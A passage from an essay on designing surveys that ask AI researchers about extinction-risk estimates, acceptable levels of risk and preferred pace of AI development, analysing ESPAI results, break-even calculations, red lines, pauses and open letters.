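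The format of a question can affect researchers' answers too. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The forecasts reached a 50% chance after 34 years in the first group and 17 years in the second.

If the question's format affects how people report small probabilities, it would change the median much more than the mean. Suppose that everyone who answered 5% or less on the basic extinction question would have written something close to zero after seeing example odds. The median would fall from 5% to almost zero. The mean would fall by less than three points, because those respondents contribute so little to it, and would still be above 13%. A few very high answers have little effect on the median, but it depends heavily on whether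 people who write 5% really mean one in 20.

Offering ranges instead of an empty box brings other problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) adapted ESPAI's basic question for a Harvard audience by adding seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The middle option, 40–60%, was also the median answer before the talk. People who are unsure often pick the middle of a scale, though this audience might have given high answers in any format. The lowest range also puts 4% and one in a million together, so it would hide much of the disagreement among researchers. Kestin and Soares also changed the question by asking people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which they acknowledge may have raised the estimates.

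### What a single number leaves out

In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Her criticism is a fair warning against treating one person's estimate as a measurement. Her article also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily the details of an estimate get lost.

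O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question instead of asking for a single probability. Open answers are good evidence of what people have in mind, but an answer like "loss of control" can't be compared with a tolerance of 5%. A survey that asks for a numerical tolerance also needs a numerical estimate of the risk.

The uncertainty in these estimates comes from disagreement between people and from each person's doubt about their own answer. Published results often don't separate the two. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts. A chart of everyone's best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

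Averages can hide disagreement just as badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 forecasters and experts split into a concerned group and a sceptical one. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. The midpoint, about 10%, describes neither group well.

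One remedy is to ask for a range as well as a best estimate. Kauk asked 241 language models for a probability and then for two bounds that they were 90% confident contained it. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates, but at the maximum setting it raised the upper bound by 2.7 points compared with medium reasoning. So a range can show a change that the best estimate doesn't, at least in language models. The models are no substitute for human respondents, though, because their answers varied only a fifth as much as the ESPAI researchers' did. They may also be partly repeating published figures, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

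A probability of 5% expresses uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, and a range around it shows how far the estimate might move with better information. Someone who says "5%, probably between 4% and 6%" and someone who says "5%, but it could be 0.1% or 40%" would accept the same bet today. But the second person has much more to gain from waiting for safety research to narrow the range, so the two could reasonably want AI to advance at different speeds.

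### What to fix before asking

The estimate and tolerance questions should specify the same event. If respondents estimate the risk of permanent disempowerment but give a tolerance for ten million deaths, nobody can compare the two answers. It also helps to ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, because the safety leaders understood "disempowerment" so differently. The question should also state the cause, unless the aim is to measure risk from all causes.

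Asking about the risk by a calendar date is better than asking about the risk "within the next 100 years", because the end of that period moves whenever someone repeats the survey. Asking about both a near and a distant date is worth the extra question. A respondent who estimates a 1% risk by 2030 and 10% by 2100 may think there is still time to reduce the danger, while one who already estimates 10% by 2030 and the same by 2100 probably won't.

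Respondents need to know what to assume about whether very capable AI will exist, how fast it will arrive, and whether governments and companies will react to warning signs. These assumptions are easy to leave out of the question. Without instructions, some respondents will assume a strong response to warning signs and others won't. If the survey also asks about preferred pace, estimates under both slow and rapid progress are especially useful because they show how much each person thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk.

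For the format, an empty box that accepts either a percentage or "1 in ___" allows very small answers without forcing them. A random half of respondents could see example odds first, which would show how much the format matters in that sample. A usable question might read:

*Suppose AI matches or surpasses the best humans at all mental and physical tasks by 2030, and governments adopt no new AI safety rules. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 1 January 2100? Give your best estimate as a percentage or as "1 in ___", then a low and a high figure that you are 90% confident contain the right answer.*

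## Asking how much risk would be acceptable

A question about risk tolerance has to match the estimate question and specify what people would gain by taking the risk and what would happen if they didn't. Many patients accept a 10% chance of dying in surgery when their disease is more likely to kill them, but hardly anyone would accept that risk for cosmetic surgery.

### Three ways to ask

A survey can ask respondents for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, have them choose between options with stated risks and benefits, or ask what condition must be met before work continues.

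| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | *What is the highest probability of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at which you would still want AI development to go on?* |
| Choice between options | *A: Development goes on now. There is a 5% chance of extinction; otherwise AI cures most diseases by 2040. B: Development stops for ten years. The chance of extinction falls to 2%; otherwise the cures come by 2050. Which do you prefer?* |
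| Condition | *Should developers stop building more capable AI until independent auditors agree that they can shut down any system they build?* |

The maximum probability of catastrophe a respondent would accept is the easiest answer to use, because readers can compare it directly with the respondent's own estimate of the risk. But respondents have to imagine the benefits themselves. If two researchers both answer 2%, but one expects AI to end most diseases and the other expects slightly better software, the first is much more cautious.

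The period matters too, because a tolerance of 1% a year adds up to a total risk of about 40% over 50 years. This complicates comparisons with everyday dangers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But safety standards for planes have to work for millions of flights a year, while a 10% estimate for AI usually covers the whole technology over years or decades. Severity is still a reason to accept less risk from AI, since an AI catastrophe could kill everyone and a plane crash can't.

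Asking respondents to choose between set options fixes the benefits, so everyone judges the same trade-off. Health economists have long used a version called the standard gamble. A patient chooses between living with an illness and taking a treatment that either cures or kills, and the interviewer changes the odds until the patient has no preference. An AI survey could work the same way, by raising the risk in the risky option for people who choose it and lowering it for people who don't. The first number respondents see tends to pull their later answers towards it, so organisers should vary it at random. It is harder to deal with respondents who don't believe the stated risk. A researcher who thinks the real risk is 30% may answer with that in mind, whatever number the question gives.

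Field's question about when to build AGI resembles a choice of this kind, but it doesn't include any risks or benefits. Its options also aren't all about AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces them in full, and the last one is about developing "more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible", with no mention of AGI. Someone could want more general systems quickly and still want to stop short of AGI.

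Conditions are closest to how laws and company policies work, and many people find them more natural than percentages. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment (methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He gives a condition but no maximum acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also put a condition to the public, offering respondents the option of a halt "until proven controllable and safe". The weakness of conditions is that each respondent decides what words like "safe" mean.

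### No known maximum from AI researchers

No published survey appears to have asked AI or machine-learning researchers for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, so there is no distribution or median of their tolerances to report. Anyone who claims that "researchers accept a 5% risk of extinction" is probably mistaking ESPAI's median estimate of the risk for the level researchers would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did ask for a numerical tolerance, but they asked national security practitioners.

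Individual researchers sometimes hint at how much risk they would accept. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The risk he would accept is presumably below 10%, but it could be 5% or one in a million.

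Conduct is a worse guide to how much risk people would accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have mentioned estimates of about 10–25% while their companies go on developing AI. They may tolerate less risk than that but, like the engineers who signed the open letter, see no point in stopping alone. A chief executive who would accept only a 1% risk would still continue if she put the risk at 15% with her company in the race and 16% if she left it to less careful rivals. A tolerance question should therefore specify, as ESPAI's pace question did, that the change applies to *all* developers.

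Some surveys only ask researchers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. These answers don't show how much risk a researcher would accept. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and would accept 1% could give the same answer as someone who puts it at 15% and would accept 30%. Many respondents may not have been thinking of catastrophe, since only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry.

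### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows what a stated maximum implies. Treat the value of not going on as zero. Going on brings a benefit *B* if there is no catastrophe and a loss *L* if there is one, and *p* is the probability of the catastrophe. The expected value of going on is:

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

This is positive when *B* is greater than *p* × (*B* + *L*), which means when:

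*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, then *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, and the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. At 10%, the expected benefit (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9).

By the same formula, a person who would accept a risk of at most *t* implicitly treats the loss as (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* times as large as the benefit.

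| Highest risk the respondent accepts | How much worse the catastrophe is than success is good |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 5% | 19 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 3 times |
| 50% | Equally large |

Survey organisers can check an answer by asking about the trade-off it implies. If someone says a 25% risk is the most they would accept, organisers can ask whether losing everything would be only three times as bad as success would be good. If that seems absurd to the respondent, they hadn't thought their answer through.

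Purely selfish people could accept high risks of catastrophe. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and AI would make each of them 10% better. She would gain the equivalent of four years if AI succeeds and lose 40 if it causes a catastrophe, so she breaks even at a risk of 4 ÷ 44, or about 9%. If AI would double the value of each year, she breaks even at 50%. Counting future generations doesn't necessarily lower these figures, because they would share the benefits of success as well as the losses from a catastrophe. If the potential gain and loss grow by the same factor, the break-even risk doesn't change.

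Economists have asked a similar question about society as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what is the highest probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster growth that AI is expected to bring. The answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable. If a tenfold rise in income makes life only twice as good, a calculation that counts it as ten times as good will lead the planner to accept far too much risk.

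Regulators often set risk limits without a calculation of this kind. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Those frameworks normally require measures to reduce an intolerable risk, which is less strict than requiring the activity to stop.

### Objections to the calculation

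Some people believe that no benefit could make up for human extinction, so they treat the loss as infinite. As *L* grows without limit, the break-even probability shrinks to zero, and even a one-in-a-billion risk is too much. But stopping AI also leaves some chance of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that AI could have helped to prevent. If the loss is literally infinite, both options have an infinite expected loss, and the formula can't rank them.

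A more workable version is to choose whichever option makes extinction least likely and ignore the other benefits. Someone who reasons this way would accept AI only if it lowered the total risk of extinction. If a survey asks only for a percentage, this person will probably answer 0%, and so will someone who thinks AI's benefits are trivial. A follow-up question about their reasons would distinguish the two.

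Consent is a separate problem, because the calculation adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. The complaint in the title is that the industry is risking other people's lives.

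Suppose AI would give everyone 20 extra years of life. A dying man with two years left would gain 20 and could lose only two, so he breaks even at a 91% risk of death (20 ÷ 22). A child with 80 years ahead of her breaks even at 20% (20 ÷ 100). If we add their gains and losses together, the break-even risk is 33% (40 ÷ 122). At a risk of 30%, going ahead would therefore increase their combined expected years of life, but it would reduce the child's, and she would be right to refuse.

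The dying man hasn't consented to a delay that will kill him either, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of stopping. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and on that view the child has the stronger claim. One practical response is to make consent a separate condition. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A survey could measure how much consent matters to researchers by asking what risk they would accept for themselves and then what risk they would impose on everyone.

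I find the last objection, that waiting is also an option, the most damaging for survey design. The break-even formula compares going ahead with never going ahead, which few people propose. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay that recommends an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

Suppose that waiting would cut the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *r*, at a cost *C* in delayed benefits. Waiting is better than going on now when:

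(*p* − *r*) × (*B* + *L*) > *C*

Marta, the researcher who would tolerate a 10% risk, estimates the risk at 5% and thinks a few more years of safety research would cut it to 2%. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, going ahead now is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than never going ahead. But waiting is worth 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8, minus whatever is lost through the delay. If that loss is a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.7, still well above 0.5. Going ahead now would then make sense for her only if the present risk were below 3%.

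With the same values, the maximum risk Marta would accept is 10% if the alternative is to give up AI for good and 3% if the alternative is to wait. If a question doesn't name the alternative, some people will assume one and some the other, and nobody will be able to separate their answers afterwards.

### What surveys have found about conditions

Researchers have answered questions about conditions for developing AI, but their answers don't give a number for acceptable risk. The best-known answers come from a survey of 475 respondents that accompanied the AAAI (2025) presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, an article in The Decoder, reports that 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics for the panel's report. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of survey respondents put designing AI systems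 with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing AGI, and 23% chose pursuing AGI.

The 77% may be based on well under 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only 31% chose the topic of embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot). Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are exact multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the margin of error from chance alone would be about plus or minus 6.5 percentage points. That would still leave a large majority, but the people who chose to answer questions about AGI may not resemble the members who skipped them.

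The survey also asked about halting AGI research until such systems can be fully controlled. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that a notable minority favoured a halt, while most respondents either didn't support one or thought nobody could enforce it. A researcher who wants a halt but expects other countries to ignore it still has a low tolerance for risk. Counting her with the people who think AGI is safe enough would make researchers look more tolerant than they are.

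Most respondents wanted an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and most didn't want research paused until control was complete. These two results are consistent with each other and compatible with a typical risk tolerance of either 0.1% or 20%.

An older survey found much stronger agreement. Schuett led *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) before the survey on thresholds. It went to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, including one about pausing when dangerous capabilities appear. On average, they agreed with every statement, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. According to GovAI's *New Survey*, a summary by the research organisation behind the survey, the statements covered companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic,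 Microsoft and Meta.

The survey shows that a conditional pause already had support among specialists in spring 2023, including some inside the companies. It reveals little about how much risk they would accept, because respondents could easily agree that a company should pause over something "dangerous" without saying how dangerous a capability must be or how long the pause should last. When people agree with nearly every statement on a list, the statements probably weren't demanding enough to divide them.

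Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues did disagree, partly because they had to think about how a condition would work. The interviewers asked whether the automation of AI research should have "red lines", which they defined as limits that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments" if crossed. The 25 participants were divided, and even those who supported red lines saw problems with them.

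Red lines are hard to specify. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. A score on a coding test is easy to check, for example, but a system could pass the test without being able to improve itself, or fail it and still be dangerous. Red lines are also hard to enforce. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require surveillance they considered unjustifiable. They also worried that a line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Another company researcher thought systems might cross today's proposed thresholds without anything terrible happening, which would make the thresholds look silly in hindsight.

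Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, and often said so unprompted. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and what they were using internally. A former employee of a frontier company made the best case for red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company under pressure to keep going can't easily reinterpret a crude rule.

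The count doesn't give a reliable ratio of supporters to opponents, because the sample wasn't random, participants without a clear view were left out, and the researchers used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts into positions. Most of the objections are about whether red lines would work, so a participant who opposes them because nobody could verify them may tolerate less risk than one who supports them.

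Red lines also differ from a halt "until" something is true when the evidence is unclear. Work continues under a red line until someone shows that a system has crossed it, but stays stopped under a halt until someone shows that it is safe. The two policies could use the same safety standard and still lead to opposite decisions for years if nobody can tell whether AI systems meet it. A respondent who backs a red line but rejects a halt may be expressing a view about who should bear the burden of proof.

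### How vague words hide different tolerances

Imagine that Ines, Tom and Yuki all put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% and all answer the AAAI question:

| Researcher | Highest risk they accept | Prefers "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to direct pursuit of AGI | Thinks the present risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.1% | Yes | No |
| Tom | 2% | Yes | No |
| Yuki | 20% | Yes | Yes |

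The three respondents' tolerances differ by a factor of 200, and they disagree about whether AI development should continue as it is. The survey nevertheless counts all three as supporting the same position. Hardly anyone can oppose that position, because each respondent decides what level of risk is "acceptable".

The phrase "fully control" causes a different problem, because it can make a more cautious person's answer look less cautious. Suppose Ines is more cautious than Tom. Tom might take the phrase to mean that engineers can always shut a system down and correct it. He thinks that is five years away, so he supports a halt. Ines takes it to mean a proof that no system will ever disobey. She thinks such a proof is impossible, so she sees the proposal as a permanent ban and votes against it, preferring strict licensing.

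Experts writing on their own behalf use similar language. The ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report says it would be wrong to build AI with "a significant chance of wiping out humanity", a statement that both Yuki and Ines could agree with.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The policy never stated one, so the reviewers had to infer it from a reference to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". They recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage.

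*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts how severe each of 24 risks would be with practical safeguards in place, and deliberately kept its description of the safeguards brief. This made the question quicker to answer, but each expert had to imagine the safeguards. The study also checked for bad wording by having six experts think aloud as they worked through a trial version. They pointed out that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss compared with the other levels of severity. A few such sessions would probably have revealed that people understand "fully control" differently.

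More precise wording helps, but the forecasting researcher's warning about red lines also applies to surveys, because a condition that everyone understands may not be the one that matters. A better approach is to follow the condition by asking for a number. Suppose a respondent wants all developers to stop until auditors confirm that they can shut down any system, and would then let work continue. The survey can ask her for the probability of catastrophe today and once the auditors have confirmed this. If she answers 8% and 3%, she accepts a risk of 3% and rejects one of 8% when waiting is possible, so her maximum lies between them.

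## Asking what pace of development researchers prefer

A researcher who rejects an 8% risk of catastrophe today but would accept a 3% risk after an audit wants a delay. Survey organisers can also ask about speed directly. Questions about speed are easier to answer than questions about probabilities, and they include people whose reasons are unrelated to catastrophe, such as lost jobs or delayed medicines. But "slower" can mean anything from slightly smaller budgets to a near-standstill, so wording matters at least as much in a question about pace as in one about risk.

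### ESPAI's question and the answers

The best evidence on AI researchers' preferred pace is a single question from the 2023 ESPAI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally".

| Preferred rate of progress | Share who chose it |
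|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

The five shares add up to 100%, so none of them is a "don't know" option. People without an opinion had to skip the question or pick one of the five options, and the middle one is the obvious choice. Some of the 26.9% who chose it may not have had a view about speed.

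In total, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower, but the table doesn't include the number of people who answered, so the 3.7-point gap could be due to chance. About 2,000 people would need to have answered for a gap that size to be clearly larger than chance tends to produce, and most ESPAI questions went to only part of the sample. With 1,300 answers, roughly the number for ESPAI's question about safety research, the gap would have to be about 4.6 points. The lead would also vanish if people who wanted slower progress had been just 10% less likely to answer the survey than people who wanted faster progress.

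The same five numbers support very different headlines:

| Possible headline | Figures behind it |
|---|---|
| More AI researchers want faster progress than slower | 38.4% against 34.7% |
| Six in ten AI researchers don't want AI to speed up | 61.6% |
| Two in three AI researchers don't want AI to slow down | 65.3% |
| "Somewhat slower" is AI researchers' most popular choice | 29.9% |
| Four in five AI researchers want little or no change | 79.6% |
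| Three times as many AI researchers want AI "much faster" as "much slower" | 15.6% against 4.8% |

A campaigner for a slowdown could accurately say that 61.6% of respondents chose the current speed or slower, and an opponent could accurately say that 65.3% chose the current speed or faster. Both figures include the 26.9% who chose the current speed. A fair short summary has to give all three shares: 35% slower, 27% the current speed, and 38% faster.

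Researchers' preferred pace also can't be inferred from their support for safety work. In the same survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 65.3% did not want slower progress. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample, at least 35% of researchers must hold both views, because the two percentages add up to 35 points more than 100%.

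However the answers are added up, they also don't show which policies respondents would support. The question asks which speed would make respondents most optimistic, and someone could be most optimistic about slower progress yet oppose any law to bring it about, perhaps because they distrust the governments that would enforce it. The answers don't show how strongly people feel either. A researcher who mildly prefers "somewhat slower" counts the same as one who is terrified of the present speed.

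### What "current speed" means

Respondents had to compare their preferred speed with the current speed, but they may have interpreted "current speed" differently. Most respondents to another ESPAI question reported that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. If AI progress is accelerating, "current speed" could mean either that AI keeps improving at today's rate or that it keeps speeding up as it has been.

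If progress has been speeding up by 20% a year, five more years on that trend would bring about 7.4 years' worth of progress at today's rate, compared with five if the rate stayed constant. A researcher who took "current speed" to mean a constant rate was therefore asking for about a third less progress than the trend would deliver, which many people would call a slowdown.

Researchers also disagree about where the current speed will lead. ESPAI respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did. Respondents from the two groups could therefore both choose "current speed" while expecting very different levels of AI capability in 2040. This makes regional comparisons hard to interpret, because different answers about pace might reflect different forecasts rather than different preferences about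 speed.

### Why the question rules out rivals

The instruction that any change affects all projects equally removes the fear of losing to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, but that a lab slowing down alone would risk falling behind. Without the instruction, some respondents would imagine everyone slowing down and others would imagine their own company or country falling behind.

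A researcher could consistently answer "slower" to ESPAI's question and still advise her own employer not to slow down alone, if she expects less careful companies to take the lead. Similarly, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

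ESPAI's 34.7% therefore measures support for countries slowing down together. The share of researchers who would back a national slowdown if other countries did not slow down would probably be lower, but ESPAI's figure doesn't show what it would be.

The instruction also leaves unclear whether "all projects" includes safety research. A respondent who thought it did would have less reason to want a slowdown, since the main point of one is to let safety work catch up. Slowing everyone equally would also lengthen the leader's head start. If a company is six months ahead and every developer halves its speed, its closest rival will need a year to reach the leader's current position. People who distrust the current leader might not welcome that.

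A survey could learn more by asking about rivals explicitly, because there are two kinds of standoff and they need different remedies. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by carrying on *whatever* its rivals do, so a company that knew its rivals would slow down would still carry on. Only enforcement can solve that. But perhaps each company would honestly prefer to slow down as long as the others did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in that case trustworthy evidence that the others are willing may be enough. A single question would help to distinguish them: *If every other leading developer had already slowed down, and inspectors had confirmed it, would you want your own company to slow down as well?*

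*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* goes further, proposing a survey followed by a pledge. Researchers at the leading companies would promise to walk out if enough of their peers made the same promise, and an indicator would show when that threshold was close. The provisional list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek alongside the American ones, and the proposal leaves open whether Western researchers would sign without the Chinese companies. Willingness to sign such a pledge is different from a preferred pace. Someone might want much slower progress but be unable to risk their visa, or might be content with today's speed but willing to join a walkout that thousands of colleagues thought necessary.

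The effect of a walkout on the pace of AI development is also uncertain. ESPAI respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have mattered most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least. So many answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. Still, if the ranking is roughly right, limiting computing power would slow AI more than reducing the number of researchers.

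### Slowing, pausing, stopping and preparing to slow

ESPAI's options ran from "much slower" to "much faster" and didn't include a halt of any kind. Other surveys do ask about halts, and reports often combine the results as if they all measured support for a slowdown. Four positions are worth keeping apart:

| Position | What happens to AI development | What the question needs to specify |
|---|---|---|
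| Slowing | It goes on at a lower rate | How much lower, and compared with what |
| Pausing | It halts, then resumes | Which systems, and how long or until when |
| Stopping | It halts with no plan to resume | Which systems, and whether anything could end the ban |
| Preparing to slow | It goes on as before while governments and companies build the means to slow it | Who could use those means, and in what circumstances |

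In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 10 want frontier development to stop, 15 want a pause, 25 want it slower, 30 are happy with the current speed and 20 want it faster. A survey that lets each person choose one position would find 25% in favour of slowing. Adding the first three groups together would put the figure at 50%. If 20 of those happy with the current speed also want governments to be able to slow AI in an emergency, a question about preparing to slow could get 70% support, even though nobody's views have changed.

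Polls of the American public show why the wording of questions and answer options matters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A survey that offered only "stop" or "continue" would have forced people who wanted something in between to pick one, and could have made the public look either relaxed or alarmed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a majority of US adults agree that AI is moving too quickly, but agreeing doesn't commit them to a particular remedy. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast for workers to adapt might want retraining and unemployment insurance, and be happy for the research to continue.

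In a survey of researchers that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible. Some of them may be content with the current pace, so this result doesn't show how many want AI development to slow down.

A pause can delay AI less than a slowdown does. If AI development ran a fifth slower over the five years in ESPAI's question, it would lose a year's worth of progress. With a six-month pause, after which development returned to its old speed, it would lose only half a year. People who support a six-month pause may therefore be asking for less delay than the word "pause" suggests, while people who want "somewhat slower" progress may be asking for more than that phrase suggests.

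The introduction to a question can also influence the answers. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Before the question, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for such a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", but they read no argument against it. An introduction like that gives people with no firm opinion a reason to say yes. The question specifies how long the pause would last but not which kinds of AI it would cover, so each respondent can imagine a pause on the kinds they like least.

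Some pauses last until developers meet a condition, so their length is unknown at the start. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that if a system reaches the "critical" tier of OpenAI's safety policy, the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. Such a pause could last a week or twenty years. Respondents who expect the controls to arrive quickly will find it easy to support, while those who think the controls may never arrive will see it as a ban. Some people may also have read the AAAI survey's question about halting AGI research until full control is possible as describing a ban.

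One way to avoid arguments about words is to ask for an amount:

*Suppose all developers in the world have to keep to the same speed, and safety research is exempt. Between 2027 and 2032, how many years' worth of frontier AI progress would you want, measured at the average speed of 2026?*

An answer of 5 means the same pace as in 2026, 4 means a fifth slower, 4.5 matches a six-month pause, and 0 means a complete halt for the period. The organisers could then ask people who answered 0 whether they would want development to resume, and under what conditions. The drawback is that AI progress has no agreed unit, so one respondent might think of test scores and another of effects on the economy. But researchers already have to decide what counts as progress when they answer "somewhat slower", and a number at least shows how large a change they want.

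### The survey reported in November 2026

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. ESPAI's figure, from three years earlier, was 34.7%. Researchers may well have become more cautious, but these two figures can't establish that.

ESPAI respondents chose a speed, while the newer figure combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop. "More than half" could consist of 45% who want to slow down and 6% who want to stop, or the reverse, and those results would have very different implications for policy. The list of options also matters. ESPAI's was symmetrical, with two slower choices and two faster ones. If a questionnaire offers "slow", "pause" and "stop" against a single "speed up", respondents may take the greater number of slower options as a hint about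 what people normally think.

The subject is also narrower. ESPAI asked about global AI progress, which includes medical imaging, translation and robots, whereas frontier development covers only the most capable general-purpose systems. A researcher who builds software to detect tumours might want her own field to advance much faster and the race between the largest companies to slow down. She could have answered "somewhat faster" in 2023 and "slow down" in 2026 without changing her mind.

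AI also advanced faster in 2026 than in 2023, so "slower" is now relative to a faster pace. If each researcher's ideal speed had stayed the same while actual progress moved up one step on ESPAI's scale, everyone who picked "current speed" in 2023 would now pick "somewhat slower", and everyone who picked "somewhat faster" would now pick "current speed". The share who want slower progress would rise from 34.7% to 61.6%, a majority, without any researcher becoming more cautious.

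This kind of change could still matter a great deal to a policymaker. If most researchers think AI is advancing faster than they would like, it makes little practical difference to policy whether their preferred speed fell or AI sped up. The cause does matter for predicting their future views. If their preferred speed is stable, further acceleration should increase support for a slowdown, and a period of slow progress should reduce it.

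The difference could also come from who responded. Even if the two surveys had asked the same question of the same population, true support of 34.7% for a slowdown would appear as a majority in a survey where supporters were 1.9 times as likely as others to respond. A sample with more safety researchers than ESPAI's could have the same effect.

Sandle also writes that the survey suggests unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. It already had by 2023, when more than a third of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress.

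More than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Whether this holds for AI researchers in general depends on how the organisers chose their sample, so for now the finding supports a claim only about those questioned. Describing it as support for a "pause" would also be inaccurate, because neither slowing nor stopping is a pause.

Future organisers could make the comparison possible with little extra effort by giving a random half of their respondents ESPAI's question, word for word, and the other half a question about slowing or stopping frontier AI. The difference between the halves would show how much the wording affects the answers. Organisers could also compare the ESPAI half's answers with the 2023 results, provided they invited authors from the same six venues.

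### "Pacing the Frontier"

The most prominent recent evidence about people inside the leading companies is an open letter rather than a survey. More than 1,000 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Its only request is that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools, so that the world would be able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

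The letter supports preparing to slow AI development. Its signatories argue that the world "may need the option to buy time", that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. They don't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan points out, and they don't propose a speed, a date or a trigger. Reporting the letter as a call for a slowdown overstates it, because people can want the option to slow down and still hope never to use it.

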